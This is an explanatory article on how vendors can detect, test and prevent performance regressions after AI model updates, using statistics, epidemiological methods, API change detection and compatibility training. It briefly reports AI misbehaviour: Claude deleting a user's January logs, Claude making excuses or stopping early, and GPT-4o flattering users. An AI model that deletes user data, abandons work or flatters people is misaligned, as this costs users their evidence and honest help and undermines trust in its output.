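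Other recent work tries to reduce the effort this search takes. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) looked for known groups among a model's errors in recognising toxic comments. By choosing which errors to show a human annotator, it identified several groups with competitive accuracy using 2 to 10 per cent of the available labels. *CASPER* (2026) ranks slices by how likely they are to have regressed after a change of model or prompt. Its slices were also more uniform than those from two standard clustering methods. On a measure of how consistently the cases in a slice succeed or fail, its worst slice scored 74 per cent, compared with 50 and 60 per cent for theirs.

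An automated search makes the multiple comparisons problem much worse because it examines far more groups than any analyst would. Repantis and colleagues ran a search tool on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to 115 questions about long documents. The model got about half of them wrong, and the tool found groups with error rates of 85 to 93 per cent. But when they tested 41 properties of the questions and corrected for multiple comparisons, none was statistically significant.

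A related analysis split the questions into two parts, looked for patterns in the first and checked them in the second. Questions dense with names had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest in the first part but only 5 points lower in the second, as regression toward the mean would predict.

The method can also miss many real gaps. In simulations with the same sample size, it confirmed a true gap of 15 points less than 4 per cent of the time, and the gap had to be about 46 points for it to succeed 80 per cent of the time. The negative result on the 115 questions therefore doesn't show that the model's errors were random.

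The description of a discovered group can also be wrong. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites findings that a model that fails on a discovered group often does fine on the full set of examples matching the group's description. If a tool returns forty failed invoices and labels them "handwritten", the vendor should collect a fresh set of handwritten invoices, including some the assistant handled correctly, and run both versions on them.

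### When to believe a subgroup claim

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades and have developed checklists for it. ICEMAN, a set of questions described in *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics*, covers whether the researchers correctly predicted the direction of the difference, whether earlier evidence supported it, and whether a test of the difference makes chance an unlikely explanation. An older list of ten criteria, which *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension* applied to a drug trial, covers a study's design, analysis and context but gives no final score. Adapted to model updates, the main questions are these:

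| Question | More credible | Less credible |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in the group? | Everyone who joined before a fixed date, including people who left | People who are still active and call themselves long-term users |
| When did the analyst choose the group? | Before seeing the results, with a predicted direction | After noticing a striking difference |
| What did the analyst test? | The difference between groups, corrected for every group examined | Each group separately, reporting only the significant ones |
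| Does the difference recur? | Yes, in new data from the same kind of user | Nobody has checked |
| Is there a likely cause? | The update changed something this group uses more than others | None that anyone proposed beforehand |

ISIS-2 also contributed to a subgroup finding that does well on such a list. The trial tested streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, as well as aspirin. Across six trials, streptokinase reduced the odds of death by 31 per cent in patients treated within three hours of the first pain and by 14 per cent in those treated after more than six hours. The difference was statistically significant (*p* < 0.02), and the benefit declined steadily with delay. There was an obvious reason to expect this decline, since heart muscle dies while the clot remains.

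## How to test a cluster of complaints

To test a cluster of complaints, a vendor has to turn them into one specific claim, then check it on data that wasn't used to form it. Health departments have a similar problem when residents report that unusually many of their neighbours have cancer. Goodman, Naiman and colleagues (2012), in *Cancer clusters in the USA*, reviewed 428 investigations covering 567 such concerns. Investigators confirmed a raised cancer rate for 72 of the concerns (13 per cent), linked three to a suspected exposure and found a clear cause for only one.

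An AI vendor should have more success explaining a cluster of complaints than investigators have with cancer clusters. A cancer can appear decades after its cause, when many of the people exposed have moved away. A vendor knows when it released each version and can often repeat a failed task the same day.

### What counts as a case

The US guidelines for investigating cancer clusters, *Guidelines for Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer and Environmental Concerns* (Foster, Lavery and colleagues, 2022), define a cluster as more cases than expected of the same or related cancers, within a group of people, in one area, over a set period. A vendor can define a complaint cluster the same way. Suppose users say a coding assistant has become forgetful. A case could be any session on a named version, since a given date, in which the assistant repeats a finished step or contradicts its earlier decision.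 Staff should apply this definition without knowing which sessions were resumed, or they may find forgetfulness where they expect it.

The guidelines let investigators combine different cancers that have a known or suspected common cause, and a vendor should likewise group different symptoms that may share a cause. The 2026 bug in Claude Code's resumed sessions caused forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. A definition that covered only forgetfulness would have missed some cases, while one as broad as "Claude got worse" would have included unrelated complaints.

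When people report a suspected cancer cluster, health departments record each report on a standard form and confirm the diagnoses in a cancer registry. A model vendor could use a similar form for complaints, asking for the model version, the time, the settings, how long the session had been running, the request and the expected result. Staff could then check the transcript if the user agrees, and count each person once no matter how often they post.

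The vendor also has to set the boundaries of the cluster before counting complaints. Foster and colleagues warn that investigators can accidentally create or hide a cluster by changing the area. Suppose a product has 100 features, each averaging two complaints a week. The chance that a given feature gets seven or more in a week is about 0.45 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is about 36 per cent. An analyst who notices such a feature and calculates the odds for it alone will wrongly rule out chance. Statisticians call this the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, after a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

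The remedy is to choose the boundary using the existing complaints and test it using only complaints that arrive later. Similarly, Goodman and colleagues did not count residents' concern about all cancers as confirmed if an investigation found a raised rate only for some types or groups.

A good boundary also follows the likely cause. Foster and colleagues give the example of cancer cases that fall within the area served by a water system rather than within a census tract. For the forgetful assistant, "resumed sessions" is a better boundary than "customers in Germany".

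### How many complaints to expect

Epidemiologists divide the number of cases by the number they would expect if the group had the same rates as a comparison population. Suppose that before an update, two in every 10,000 people who resumed sessions complained of forgetfulness each week. If 50,000 people now resume sessions, the vendor should expect ten complaints a week. If it gets 24, the ratio is 2.4, and chance would produce a count that high about once in 8,000 weeks.

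This calculation depends on an up-to-date count of users. If the vendor used an old count of 25,000, it would expect five complaints and get a ratio of 4.8, twice the correct figure. The calculation also assumes that people complain independently, which they rarely do on a forum. The vendor can compare this week's complaints with those from past weeks. If the weekly total has often jumped to 20 or more without any fault, 24 is not unusual.

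Foster and colleagues advise against using statistical significance to decide whether to continue investigating, and they recommend further assessment of some patterns that don't meet the definition of a cluster. This also makes sense for AI products, because a rare fault may produce only five detailed complaints. Engineers can study those five sessions closely for anything they have in common.

### The log of changes

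Next, the vendor plots the cases by the date each failure happened, not the date the user posted about it, and compares them with a log of every change it made. The log has to include server settings, experiments and gradual releases as well as new models.

Complaints that closely follow an update are weak evidence that it caused the problem if the vendor changes its product constantly. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists one version of Claude Code on 17 April and another on 18 April, so almost any complaint that week would have followed a release by a day or two. The evidence is stronger if failures rise as the change reaches a larger share of users and fall after the vendor withdraws it.

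Overlapping changes can also hide a match between complaints and a particular change, as Anthropic's three changes did in 2026. A vendor that plots all complaints on one line may find no clear start date, but separate lines for forgetfulness, shallow work and short answers might each show one.

### What the affected users share

Drug regulators have long searched for patterns in reports from doctors and patients without knowing how many people had each side effect. One method, disproportionality analysis, flags a side effect for investigation when it accounts for a much larger share of reports about one drug than of reports about other drugs.

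The same method works for complaints. Suppose a vendor has 400 complaints from users of resumed sessions, of which 120 mention forgetfulness, and 6,000 from other users, of which 300 do. The proportional reporting ratio is

(120/400)/(300/6,000) = 30%/5% = 6

with a 95 per cent interval of about 5.0 to 7.2 if people complained independently. Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Suzanne Davis proposed a widely used threshold in 2001: a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The forgetfulness complaints pass easily.

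But a ratio of 6 doesn't mean that users of resumed sessions are six times as likely to have the problem. Both percentages are shares of complaints, so the ratio would be the same whether those 400 complaints came from 10,000 users or 100,000. The table is based on an assumed 150,000 other users.

| Users of resumed sessions | Forgetfulness complaints per 1,000 of them | Per 1,000 other users | Ratio of these rates |
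|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 40,000 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.6 |

In the last row, people who resume sessions complain of forgetfulness less often than others do. Forgetfulness makes up a large share of their complaints only because they complain even less about everything else. Even the rates in the table don't measure how often people are harmed, because many people who have a problem never report it.

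The ratio can also fall because a fault has several symptoms. If 800 more users of resumed sessions complained about reaching their usage limits too soon, as some did during the 2026 bug, forgetfulness would account for only 120 of 1,200 complaints and the ratio would drop to 2, even though the assistant had not become less forgetful for any user.

Publicity can instead raise the ratio. Suppose a popular post blames resumed sessions for forgetfulness, and 200 more people who resume sessions write in to agree. The ratio rises to 10.7 without any change to the product. Television coverage had a similar effect on reports about Eltroxin in New Zealand. In the spring of 2026, Axios reported that Claude users had spent weeks swapping anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed. A vendor in that position should calculate the ratio from complaints made before the theory spread,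 if there are enough of them.

The vendor should also calculate the ratio for the months before the update. Long sessions strain an assistant's memory anyway, so a rise from 5 to 6 gives little reason to suspect the update. If the ratio rose from 1 to 6, the vendor has good reason to examine resumed sessions.

### Rerunning the failed tasks

To test the lead, the vendor takes tasks from the complaints and runs them repeatedly on both versions. The runs have to use the same harness build that customers have, because tests through the API would have missed all three of Anthropic's faults in 2026. They also have to recreate the suspected condition, which for resumed sessions means stopping for over an hour halfway through.

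Suppose the vendor runs 100 attempts in each condition and gets these numbers of successes:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted session | 80 | 80 |
| Session resumed after a long pause | 78 | 52 |

The new version does 26 points worse in resumed sessions and no worse in uninterrupted ones. The standard error of that difference is about 8.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Without the uninterrupted sessions, the vendor could not tell whether the pause mattered or the new version was worse everywhere.

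Testers should hide which version produced each result from the people or programs grading it. They should also alternate between versions throughout the day, so that busy hours on the servers affect both equally. If each task has one pass-or-fail result per version, McNemar's test can compare the number of tasks that only the old version passed with the number that only the new version passed.

Testers must rerun both versions on the saved tasks. Suppose the old and new versions each succeed 80 per cent of the time on every task. Users save only the new version's failures, so its recorded success rate on those tasks is zero. If testers reran only the old version, it would score about 80 per cent and wrongly seem far better.

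Even a fair rerun of the reported tasks can't show how widespread a loss is, because users reported only tasks that had gone wrong. The vendor needs fresh tasks of the same kind, such as new invoices with the same layout as the bookkeeper's, chosen before anyone has seen either version attempt them. Before testing, it should also decide how many runs to do and how large a drop would count as a loss. If the drop appears again, the vendor can switch off the suspected change and see whether the results recover.

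### Watching for changes over time

Some vendors and outsiders run the same tests every day instead of waiting for complaints. They can plot the results on a control chart, a method Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s. The chart flags any result outside a set range, usually three standard deviations above or below the average.

Suppose a tester runs 50 tasks a day and the assistant normally solves half. The standard deviation of the daily score is about 7 percentage points, so a chart with limits at three standard deviations gives an alarm when the score falls below roughly 29 per cent or rises above 71. If the assistant hasn't changed, this happens about once a year. But someone who watches 40 such charts, one for each type of task, should expect a false alarm about every ten days. With limits at two standard deviations, a single chart gives a false alarm about every three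 weeks.

Wide limits miss small declines. If the success rate fell from 50 to 45 per cent, this chart would take about three months on average to raise an alarm. A cumulative sum chart is faster because it adds up small shortfalls:

*S*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>t−1</sub> + 50 − *x*<sub>t</sub> − 2.5)

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is the day's success rate as a percentage. A day at 45 per cent adds 2.5 to the sum, and a normal day subtracts 2.5 on average. If the alarm is set to sound when the sum passes 45, the chart detects the five-point decline after about 17 days on average and gives a false alarm about once every 800 days.

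A tester who keeps adding data to one comparison and checks for significance each time also raises the chance of a false alarm. With an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level, that chance rises to about 14 per cent after five evenly spaced checks and about 25 per cent after 20.

Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, let a tester check the results repeatedly as they come in. Suppose the old version succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the tester suspects a fall to 50 per cent. The tester starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 after each success and by 0.5/0.2 after each failure. If the success rate is still 80 per cent, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, no matter how often the tester checks. If the rate has fallen to 50 per cent, the score reaches 20 after about 15 runs on average. The 5 per cent limit does not hold if the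 original 80 per cent figure was wrong.

### Checking an API from outside

People outside the company can test whether an API still serves the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then count how often two answers have the same token in the same position. They calculate

average match within the API's answers + average match within the copy's answers − 2 × average match between the two

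If two sources serve the same model, answers from different sources should match as often as answers from the same source, and the test result should be close to zero. In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting quantization or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). In the summer of 2024, it found that 11 of 31 commercial APIs did not match the Llama weights Meta had released.

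Other researchers got weaker results from this test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test detected quantization in smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time, and usually only about 5 per cent, which is no better than its false alarm rate. Two genuine copies of one model could also look different because the providers ran them on different software. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes ranking each API answer among several from the trusted copy. If the models match, every rank should be equally common.

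A trusted copy exists only for models with public weights. For Claude or GPT, an outsider has to compare today's answers with ones saved earlier from the same API. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap way to do this, which is to record the probabilities a model assigns to a single token. The method could detect as little as one step of further training, but many APIs don't reveal these probabilities.

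Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid the need for them by finding prompts where two tokens are almost tied for first place. At temperature *T*, if one token leads the other by *δ* in the model's internal scores, the model chooses it with probability

1/(1 + e<sup>−*δ*/*T*</sup>)

considering only those two tokens. An exact tie gives 50 per cent. If an update creates a lead of 0.05, the probability rises to only 51 per cent at a temperature of 1, but to 99 per cent at 0.01. A few repeated requests are then enough to notice that one of the two answers has disappeared.

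Researchers checked 53 APIs daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public record directly confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. Checking every hour would have cost an average of about 52 cents a year for each API.

These tests can show when a change happened, which helps when comparing complaints with a vendor's log. They don't show whether the change did harm, because a beneficial change would also trigger them. They would also have missed Anthropic's 2026 faults, which were in the harness.

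### Daily benchmarks

A benchmark tracker measures performance directly. According to Chauvin and colleagues, a tracker called DailyBench monitored five APIs but stopped after 40 days because of the cost. MarginLab, an independent group, always tests the latest release of Claude Code itself. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* reports that Anthropic's account of its 2025 faults prompted the project.

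MarginLab runs 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change in success rate must be about 13.8 per cent to be statistically significant over one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 per cent over 350 tasks and 2.3 per cent over 1,400. The harmful length limits in Claude Code's system prompt lasted only four days, enough time for MarginLab to run about 200 tasks. With 200 tasks, a change would have to be around 7 per cent to be significant, more than twice the drop Anthropic found in one of its evaluations.

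### The 6,852 session files

Stella Laurenzo, a director at AMD who heads an AI group there, made a complaint about Claude that spread widely in April 2026 (PC Gamer, *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*). Her GitHub post included an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, with 17,871 reasoning blocks and 234,760 tool calls (InfoQ, 2026).

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted on GitHub under the name benvanik (2026), is a full version with the same three counts. According to a note at the top, Claude produced it from the user's own data. It covers four software projects between 30 January and 1 April, so it is detailed evidence about one unusually demanding way of working rather than about customers in general.

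Its main claim was that quality fell as Anthropic began hiding Claude's reasoning. The share of hidden reasoning blocks rose from 1.5 per cent on 5 March to 58 per cent on 8 March, the day someone reported the decline, and to 100 per cent by 12 March. Boris Cherny of Anthropic replied that this changed only what users saw. If he is right, the dates matched by coincidence. A more plausible cause of a decline that week is that Anthropic lowered the default effort on 4 March, a day before the hiding began.

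However, most of the measured decline came before either change. The analysis counts how many files Claude read for each edit it made:

| Week starting | Files read per edit | What Anthropic changed that week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking became the default with Opus 4.6 |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered; reasoning first hidden |
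| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug in resumed sessions began |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

About two thirds of the fall from 6.3 to 1.6 happened by the last week of February, before the first of the three faults that Anthropic later confirmed. The estimated length of Claude's reasoning followed the same pattern, falling from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late that month and 560 in the first days of March. It was about 600 after 12 March, so lowering the default effort had no visible effect on this estimate. The user may have chosen a different setting, or the estimate may be too crude, since it is based on an encrypted signature attached to each block of hidden reasoning.

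The timing better fits adaptive thinking, the feature Cherny had suspected after seeing other users' transcripts. But a new model arrived at the same time, and the user went from running one to three sessions at once in February to running five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. Reading fewer files per edit could reflect a different model, different tasks or less careful work.

Some of the most striking figures are unreliable. A script that detected Claude making excuses or stopping early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the user wrote the script in response to such incidents, and the analysis doesn't give its start date, so it may not have existed in February. The totals are also inconsistent, since the five categories of excuse add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176. Running the finished script over the older transcripts would have been a fairer comparison.

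The analysis also reports that the user used the word "simplest" 642 per cent more often, a figure that four uses before 8 March and 19 afterwards would give. API requests reportedly rose eightyfold between February and March, from 1,498 to 119,341. But the user typed 5,608 prompts in February, and each prompt normally causes at least one request, so the February log must be missing most of that month's requests.

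The analysis's apparent evidence that Anthropic was rationing reasoning at busy times depends on two early-morning hours with only 13 and 50 blocks of reasoning. With those hours included, the typical length of reasoning varied by a factor of 8.8 between hours of the day after 8 March, compared with 2.6 before. Without them, the factor after 8 March is also 2.6.

Laurenzo was still right that something was wrong. Two of Anthropic's confirmed faults fall within the period, and the rate at which the user interrupted Claude nearly doubled from 24 March, about when the bug in resumed sessions began. The data are more useful as a detailed lead than as a diagnosis. Anthropic credited users who sent feedback or posted "specific, reproducible examples online" with helping it find the faults.

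### What only the vendor can do

Outsiders can carry out part of almost every step, but at each one they lack something that only the vendor has.

| Step | Outsiders | Vendor only |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the complaint rate | Count public posts | Count the users and sessions exposed |
| Compare dates with changes | Read release notes and monitor the API | See server changes, experiments and who received them |
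| Find what cases share | Compare volunteers' settings and logs | Link each session to its server, cache and experiment |
| Rerun tasks | Test the current version and any old one still on offer | Restore a withdrawn version with its original settings |

Privacy rules limit what a vendor can do with users' conversations, as they did at Anthropic in 2025. The vendor can ask users to submit conversations, but people who agree may have different problems from people who don't. It can also have software label conversations and show staff only the totals. Anthropic used a privacy-preserving method to study about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. The same method could count repeated steps in resumed and uninterrupted sessions on each version. Some labels would be wrong, but if errors were about equally common in every group, they would bias the comparison between groups less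 than the totals. If the system hides totals for small groups to protect people's identities, it may hide the group with the fault.

The old version may also be gone. A fair rerun needs the old weights, system prompt, settings, harness and serving software, and a vendor that kept only the weights can't reproduce a fault that came from the other parts. Tasks that depend on websites or outside tools may no longer behave as they did. Outsiders can lose their evidence too. For example, benvanik reports that Claude deleted the January logs, which covered much of the work from before the decline.

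If the old version is no longer available, graders can still compare its saved answers with new ones, not knowing which are which. This can reveal a change across many tasks, but one saved answer isn't enough to tell how often the old version got the bookkeeper's invoices right. Sometimes the vendor can undo the suspected change in the current version, as Anthropic did when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time. That works for an instruction or a setting, but a vendor can undo a round of training only if it saved a copy of the weights from before.

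## How updates can preserve what users relied on

A vendor that keeps an old version's weights can train the new version to agree with the old one where the old one was right, or send some requests back to the old one. Keeping the old model unchanged would avoid every negative flip but give up every improvement, so these methods are compromises between the two.

### Imitating the old model

Focal distillation, which Yan and colleagues developed for image classifiers, is now mainly of historical interest, but later methods build on it. An image classifier gives each possible label a score and picks the highest. Ordinary training penalises the model when it gives the correct label a low probability. Focal distillation adds a penalty for departing from the old model's scores:

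total loss = ordinary loss + Σ [*α* + *β* × *r*(*i*)] × *D*(*i*)

Here *D*(*i*) is half the squared distance between the two models' scores for image *i*, and *r*(*i*) is 1 if the old model labelled the image correctly and 0 if it didn't. The best setting was *α* = 1 and *β* = 5, which makes the pull towards the old model six times as strong on images it got right as on images it got wrong.

When Yan and colleagues trained the same small model design twice, negative flips made up 6.44 per cent of all test photographs. Focal distillation cut this to 2.35 per cent, and the error rate rose only from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent.

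Focal distillation sacrificed more accuracy when the new model was a real improvement. Moving to a bigger design cut the error rate from 30.24 to 25.85 per cent, with negative flips on 4.89 per cent of all photographs. With focal distillation, negative flips fell to 2.92 per cent, but the error rate was 26.53 per cent. Since the gain in accuracy equals positive flips minus negative flips, positive flips must have fallen from 9.28 to 6.63 per cent. The method prevented about 2.0 percentage points of new errors but gave up about 2.7 points of fixes. A long-term user might well accept that trade-off, but a newcomer would have no reason to.

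### Averaging out the randomness

Retraining causes flips partly by chance, so averaging several models reduces them. Yan and colleagues compared two groups of 16 small models, averaging the scores within each group. Negative flips fell to 1.70 per cent of all photographs, and the error rate fell to about 26 per cent. However, a vendor using this method would have to run 16 models for every request.

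In *ELODI*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022) got most of this benefit from a single model. They trained eight copies of the new design from different random starting weights and averaged their scores for each image. They then trained one more model to match those averages on the ten highest-scoring labels, and discarded the eight copies. If a label's score has variance *v* across copies, the average of eight copies has variance *v*/8. A model that learns the average therefore depends less on the randomness of any one training run.

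In an update from a small design to a larger one, this method cut negative flips from 4.30 to 2.11 per cent of all photographs, and the error rate fell from 24.66 to 23.10 per cent. To get this result, the vendor has to train nine models instead of one, and must have trained the old version in the same way. For an old version trained normally, Zhao and colleagues add a second term that pulls the new model's scores towards the old one's.

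### Mixing old and new weights

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, found a cheaper method for small text classifiers. They started the new training run from the old model's weights, used both old and new data, and then mixed the two sets of weights:

mixed weights = *a* × old weights + (1 − *a*) × new weights

In one test, a model sorted requests to a virtual assistant into 60 types. Normal retraining with 500 examples added to the original 1,000 raised accuracy from 81.8 to 83.4 per cent, but caused negative flips on 3.3 per cent of all test requests. A mixed model was just as accurate and had negative flips on 1.4 per cent. On questions to a bank, mixing reduced negative flips from 3.0 to 0.8 per cent compared with normal retraining, but also reduced accuracy from 86.2 to 85.5 per cent.

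The mixed model takes no more compute to run than either original, and a vendor can change *a* without retraining, for example after complaints. But mixing works only if the two sets of weights are close together. When Schumann and colleagues retrained a model without starting from the old one, its weights ended up three times as far from the old weights, and most mixtures of the two models were inaccurate. The old weights also contain nothing about categories that the update adds. When a news classifier gained a fourth topic, mixing produced about as many negative flips as normal retraining.

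New categories are a problem in themselves, because they compete with the old ones. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, changed the ordinary loss to

−log [e<sup>*z*<sub>y</sub> + Δ<sub>y</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>*z*<sub>j</sub> + Δ<sub>j</sub></sup>]

where *z*<sub>j</sub> is the score for label *j*, *y* is the correct label, and Δ is a positive constant for new labels and zero for old ones. This gives new labels a head start during training, so the model has to learn a wider lead for the old ones. The head start disappears when training ends, but the wider lead remains. Because this alone makes the model worse at new labels, the method adds focal distillation from both the old model and a normally trained new one.

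Margin-preserving training reduced negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, when an ImageNet classifier grew from 500 to 1,000 categories. Negative flips fell from 9.15 to 6.09 per cent of all test photographs in the old categories, while the overall error rate barely changed (32.88 and 32.76 per cent). The method of Zhao and colleagues left more negative flips (7.61 per cent) but had a slightly lower error rate (32.13 per cent). It also needs eight extra models, while margin-preserving training needs only one.

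### An adapter for language models

Companies often customise a language model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for one task. After the underlying model changes, they have to train a new adapter, which causes negative flips. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, start with a normally trained new adapter and train it further. At each token in the training data, they check whether the adapter predicts the correct one. If it does, they pull it towards the normal new model, and if it doesn't, they pull it towards the old one:

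loss = (1/*n*) Σ [*m*<sub>i</sub> × KL(old, adapter) + (1 − *m*<sub>i</sub>) × KL(new, adapter)]

Here *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the adapter's prediction for token *i* is wrong and 0 if it is right. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The vendor needs the old model only during this training, so running the product costs no more than before.

The results below are for HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and GSM8K, a mathematics test. Negative flips are reported as a share of all questions.

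| Update | Test | Negative flips: normal adapter | With MUSCLE | Accuracy: normal adapter | With MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2 | HellaSwag | 10.27% | 6.10% | 72.91% | 79.53% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | HellaSwag | 3.09% | 3.33% | 78.02% | 77.86% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | GSM8K | 5.88% | 4.17% | 48.18% | 50.68% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | GSM8K | 2.01% | 1.97% | 30.02% | 26.99% |

The largest cut in negative flips, 41 per cent for Llama, is due in good part to higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to make new ones. If the old and new versions had erred independently, negative flips would have affected 19.7 per cent of questions with the normal adapter and 14.9 per cent with MUSCLE. The actual rates were 52 and 41 per cent of those figures, respectively, so after allowing for accuracy, MUSCLE cut negative flips by only about a fifth.

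The rise in accuracy may come from combining what both models had learned, as Echterhoff and colleagues suggest. Their main comparison can't rule out the extra training as the cause, because it doesn't include an adapter that trained for longer without the old model. In the last row, the old model solved only 3 per cent of the problems, and imitating it did more harm than good.

### Old errors and new safeguards

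Compatibility training can also preserve mistakes. When the new model's prediction is wrong, MUSCLE deliberately pulls it towards the old model's, even if that was wrong too. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that users learn to cope with familiar errors. The bookkeeper, who checks dates but not totals, would be better off with an assistant that kept misreading dates than one that started getting totals wrong. But a new customer who checks nothing would get the same misread dates. The old model's biases could also pass to the new one. Echterhoff and colleagues mention this risk but did not test it.

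Training a new model to imitate only the old model's right answers will probably prevent fewer regressions than training it to imitate the wrong ones too. When Yan and colleagues applied focal distillation only to images the old model had labelled correctly, negative flips fell from 6.44 to 5.25 per cent of all images. Adding an equal base weight for every image, including those the old model got wrong, brought them down to 2.75 per cent.

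For a chatbot, someone also has to decide which old answers were right. If OpenAI had treated a thumbs-up as proof of a right answer, this kind of training would have taught GPT-4o's successor to keep flattering people. A vendor should therefore exclude habits it wants to remove from the training, even if users like them.

Safeguards can cause negative flips too. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, taught a small model that answers questions about images to decline questions with no valid answer. The method sets a limit in advance on how many right answers can be lost. A simple classifier estimates whether a question is answerable, and a cut-off chosen on separate questions keeps losses within the limit. If the estimate falls below the cut-off, the software replaces the model's answer with "none of the above"; otherwise, it leaves the answer unchanged.

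| Method | Unanswerable questions declined | Right answers lost, out of 5,626 answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.6% | – |
| Budget of zero | 61.9% | 0 |
| Budget of 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA, an earlier training method | 64.7% | 62 |
| Direct training on refusals | 87.5% | 140 |
| Same classifier with its default cut-off | 92.2% | 298 |

The earlier method also corrected 41 wrong answers, so its overall accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 0.37 points despite the 62 losses. Zhang's method can't correct errors, because it only replaces answers with refusals. It also declined fewer unanswerable questions than direct training on refusals. For dangerous requests, a vendor should usually accept more lost answers, but the budget makes that choice explicit.

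### Sending requests back to the old model

A vendor can also leave the new model unchanged and send the old one any requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tested whether anyone can predict those requests. They studied five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and separately analysed the much larger jump from Llama 2 to 3. The six benchmarks were MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple choice), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming).

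| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Confidence | How probable the model's own answer is |
| Margin | The best option's lead over the second |
| Attention entropy | How widely the model spreads its attention over the text |
| Output divergence | How much the two versions' probabilities for the options differ |
| Likelihood drift | How much more probable a written answer is under one version than the other |
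| Token divergence | How much their next-token probabilities differ, averaged over an answer |
| Representation drift | How much their internal activity differs on the same text |

Sheng and Lu tested whether combining the new model's confidence with another signal was better than confidence alone at predicting negative flips, which are answers that went from right to wrong after the update. They scored each method by the probability that it ranked a random negative flip as riskier than a random answer that stayed right. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

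On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85, and the old model's margin and attention entropy rarely helped. Confidence was usually enough on GSM8K too. On MATH, likelihood drift and token divergence clearly improved predictions for three of the five updates. They also helped most often in programming, but those tests had only 10 to 40 negative flips per update. No signal worked best everywhere, and combining several rarely beat the best one.

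Output divergence scored 0.94 to 1.00 as a predictor of negative flips on MMLU-Pro, but this is nearly circular because any change to an answer the old model got right is a negative flip. The old model's low confidence predicted negative flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro but hardly better than guessing on HumanEval, so they were not simply its hardest questions.

These scores cover only questions that the old model got right, and a vendor can't identify those questions in live traffic. On all MMLU-Pro questions, the score for confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong, and sending those back doesn't help.

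Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10 per cent of questions to the old model. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Update and test | Negative flips repaired using the new model's confidence | Repaired by comparing versions | Right answers lost by comparing versions | Net change in accuracy by comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 18 of 45 | 12 of 45 | about 16 | −0.3 points |
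| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 4 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 8 | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 0 of 17 | 5 of 17 | 2 | +1.8 points |

The only clear gain was three problems out of 164, and Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results. This is very weak evidence that the method would help in a product. Comparing versions would also take a lot of compute, because the old model has to process every request even though it answers only 10 per cent of them.

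### From small models to frontier systems

None of these studies tested a training method or fallback on a frontier model. The evidence that the problem extends across language models is stronger than the evidence that the remedies do. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested six model families on judging search results and found that, in every family, newer versions got many answers wrong that older versions had gotten right. In nearly every family, a prompt with a detailed rubric caused many more of these losses than a simpler prompt.

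Mixing weights seems the most practical option for a modest update that starts from the previous version's weights, but it is unlikely to work between models with different designs. Training eight extra copies of a frontier model from scratch would be far too expensive, though a vendor might afford several copies of a short final training stage.

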